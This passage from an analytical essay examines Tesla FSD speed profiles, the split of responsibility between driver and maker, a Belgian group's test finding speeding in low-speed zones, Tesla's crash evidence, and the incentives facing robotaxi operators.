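Each profile combines several choices, so an owner who wants to keep up with fast motorway traffic also gets more overtaking. A Teslarati reviewer tried Mad Max on a road with a 55 mph limit where other drivers often went above 80 mph, and thought it suited some of that traffic well. But the reviewer sometimes switched down to the "Hurry" profile, partly because Mad Max tried to pass slower cars on the right.

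The profiles also change with software updates. Some owners complained that "Standard" was too fast, and in January 2026 one video showed a car in the "Mad Max" profile driving at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. Because Tesla decides how the car drives under each profile, the risks the car takes may change even if the owner never changes the setting.

This weakens the argument that a personal setting makes the user morally responsible for the result. Someone who set Contissa and colleagues' dial to 0.6 could at least work out that k was 1.5, but a Tesla owner who picks Hurry can't calculate a comparable figure.

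NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the Mad Max speed profile in October 2025 and said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Tesla was still offering the profile in August 2026.

That month, many owners wanted the maximum speed control back. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, replied that it was "an anti pattern", a software engineer's term for a common solution that creates more problems than it solves. He added that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences".

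Learning from drivers could make the car slower as well as faster, since many of them take over when it speeds. But it would learn only from the people in the car, who can correct its speed by taking over or pressing the accelerator. Cyclists have no way to tell the car that it is going too fast.

One owner replied to Elluswamy that Tesla should then start accepting liability for speeding tickets. A writer for Electrek (2026) similarly complained that drivers are accountable for their speed but have lost the tool for setting it. The writer therefore uses FSD on the highway and drives the side streets by hand. Another owner, posting on a Cybertruck forum as browncowboy, pointed out that drivers can still set a maximum speed, but not below 50 mph. The setting therefore helps on a snowy highway but not outside a school.

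These owners mostly wanted to be able to slow the car down. Some were worried about fines rather than pedestrians, but pedestrians would have benefited anyway. Taking a choice away from users protects outsiders only if whoever makes it instead is more careful.

### A test in Brussels

In July 2026, johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD on streets where people walk and cycle. The group drove a Model 3 about 400 km over three days.

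According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*, the car ran FSD version 14.2.2.6 in the Standard profile. The testers had not asked it to speed. They set the speed offset, which lets a driver ask for more or less than the limit, to zero, and switched off a setting that adjusts the maximum speed to the context.

| Type of street | Tested | What the car did |
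|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | 29 stretches | Exceeded the limit on 16 (55%) |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 12 zones | Exceeded the limit in 5 (42%) |
| Cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists | No count reported | Repeatedly tried to overtake |

On the 16 stretches where the car broke the 30 km/h limit, its top speed averaged 44 km/h. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites a World Health Organization figure that a car at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as one at 30 km/h. Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 would save the people in the car 38 seconds per kilometre, but they would actually save less because 44 km/h was a peak speed.

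The person supervising the car stopped several of its attempts to overtake cyclists, acting as the safeguard that Tesla and the regulators describe. But this driver was a tester looking for mistakes, and an ordinary owner driving home from work might not have reacted in time. *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, a letter by Mütze from the European Transport Safety Council, raises this problem and cites a finding by US investigators that drivers' overreliance on an assisted driving system had contributed to two fatal crashes.

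The car also made supervision harder by showing the driver a speed limit that was too high on about 90% of the tested stretches, in some cases after briefly displaying the correct 30 km/h sign. A driver who trusted the screen would have had no reason to slow down.

The group also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. So the results don't suggest that the car puts its passengers first in every encounter. But it also drove too fast for streets where someone might step out.

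The test involved one car, one software version and roads the group selected, so it can't show how often FSD speeds in general. The group also didn't compare profiles, so we can't tell from the results whether Sloth would have stayed within the limits or how much worse Mad Max would have been.

Johanna.be sent its report to the Flemish transport ministry and to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which had approved FSD in April. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. The ministry's spokesperson called FSD a learning system and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

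### Tesla's evidence on speed and crashes

Tesla did not reply when Reuters asked about the Belgian test. Earlier in September it had released a study finding that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and drive at the speed of the traffic around them.

Tesla makes a similar argument in *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators. It asks them to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with surrounding traffic. To support this, Tesla took 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle nearby.

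This is a reasonable argument on a motorway, where a car much slower than the rest may provoke dangerous overtaking. It is much weaker on a street with a school, because matching other speeding cars doesn't make a collision any less dangerous for a child. And if every car matched the others, the limit would have no effect. The argument also doesn't seem to explain the car's speeds in Brussels, which were even higher when traffic was flowing freely.

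The samples may also have missed the kind of speeding that the Belgian group found, because they include only cases in which the car exceeded the limit it had detected. A car that detects a limit of 50 km/h and drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would not be included.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities produced much better results than the Belgian test. FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. To pass, the car had to obey traffic law without the trained safety driver having to intervene, but a test could still have counted as a pass if the driver let the car do 25 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. Tesla drove the six routes 611 times in total, so many of the tests must have taken place on the same few streets.

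According to Tesla's figures for North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The reduction was largest on main roads and smallest on local access roads, where people are most likely to be walking or cycling. Local access roads made up only about 4% of the distance driven with FSD in 2025.

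The comparison doesn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and Tesla acknowledges that drivers may turn FSD on in easier conditions. It also measures the software and a supervising human together.

Tesla's collision figures could also miss some of the crashes that matter most to people outside the car. Tesla gives airbag deployments as an example of severe collisions and near-deployments as an example of minor ones. Both are signs of a hard blow to the car, which hitting a cyclist may not cause.

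None of this shows whether faster profiles cause more crashes. Tesla breaks down its crash rates by type of road, by year and quarter, and by whether FSD was on, but not by profile. Nobody else seems to have published crash rates by profile either. Even with those figures, a simple comparison could mislead. Impatient people may choose Mad Max and also supervise it less carefully, which would make the profile look less safe than it is. It would look safer than it is if they use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

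Tesla could get a more reliable answer by comparing crashes before and after an update that makes the Standard profile faster, since the same owners would be driving the same roads. It could also assign new owners different default profiles at random, but it would be hard to justify making some cars faster near schools to measure the effect on injuries.

### Who chooses and who pays

The table compares a Tesla whose owner supervises it with a Tesla Robotaxi, which carries passengers without a driver.

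| | Owner's car using FSD | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses how fast it drives | The owner, from five profiles | Tesla |
| Who decides what that means on the road | Tesla | Tesla |
| Who gains from speed | The people in the car | The rider, and Tesla if it can sell more rides |
| Who answers for speeding | The driver | No driver is available to blame |
| Who bears the risk of injury | People in the car and outsiders | Riders and outsiders |

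In an owner's car, Tesla and the driver share control, but only the driver pays the fine for speeding. Tesla gains if customers enjoy a car that drives fast, and it loses little when that car exceeds the speed limit, though owners who get tickets may complain or stop using FSD. Pedestrians have less influence on Tesla than owners do because they aren't customers.

A $200 fine would matter to most owners if they got it every time they sped, but they usually aren't caught. If a driver saves 30 seconds by speeding and has a one-in-10,000 chance of being fined, the expected fine is two cents. Half a minute is worth more than that to most people. Speed cameras would change this calculation much more than a warning on the screen would.

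Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have answered concerns about FSD by saying that the driver is responsible. This is fair when someone chooses the Mad Max profile to speed, but less fair in the Brussels test, where the software chose the speed and the screen displayed the wrong limit.

### When the rider is only a customer

A robotaxi rider doesn't buy the car, choose its profile or supervise it, so nobody has to persuade the rider to buy a car with a harm-minimising program rather than a self-protective one, which was the difficulty in the surveys. The operator chooses the program instead, and faces the temptation to protect its passengers at other people's expense.

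Operators also gain from speed. If an average trip takes 20 minutes and faster driving saves a minute, the same car can make about 5% more trips a day. Riders may also prefer the company that gets them there sooner, so competition could push every operator toward faster driving, much as it does with carmakers.

But an operator is responsible for its whole fleet, so it has more to lose than an owner. It also has records of every journey, so it can't plausibly deny knowing that its cars speed. If each instance of speeding carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a fine, a company whose cars speed 100,000 times is almost certain to be fined. Waymo's low injury rates show that an operator can make driverless cars far safer than human drivers, though other operators may not do so.

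On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition claiming that Robotaxis in Tesla's own fleet speed through active school zones. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, the petition relies on three videos from social media, and NHTSA counts four incidents, none of which involved a crash or injury. NHTSA has not yet decided to investigate, and has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or reject the petition.

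If the claims are true, fleet ownership hasn't removed the problem, even though no impatient owner chose a fast profile for these cars. The people at risk include children. But four incidents can't show how often the cars fail in school zones, because we don't know how many they drove through correctly. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, though Lambert suspects that this is the number Tesla has registered and that fewer are in use.

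The cause may also be technical. A University of Queensland (2026) researcher who used FSD for 100 days found that it had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla said it was building its own maps to fix problems, including those with speed limits. Tesla would have little reason to do this if it wanted its cars to speed.

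Incentives still affect how a company handles a technical weakness. When the software can't determine whether a school limit applies, someone has to decide which limit the car follows. Following the lower limit sometimes delays riders by a minute needlessly, while following the higher one saves them that minute but leaves children to bear the risk of a mistake. The same choice arises in Brussels whenever the software can't determine whether the limit is 30 or 50. A company can also decide how long to keep offering rides near schools before it fixes the error.

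The cars' records could help NHTSA tell these explanations apart. If a car recognised the school zone and sped anyway, the likely cause is the priorities Tesla set. If it never recognised the zone, NHTSA could ask when Tesla learned of the problem and why the cars didn't slow down when their software was uncertain.
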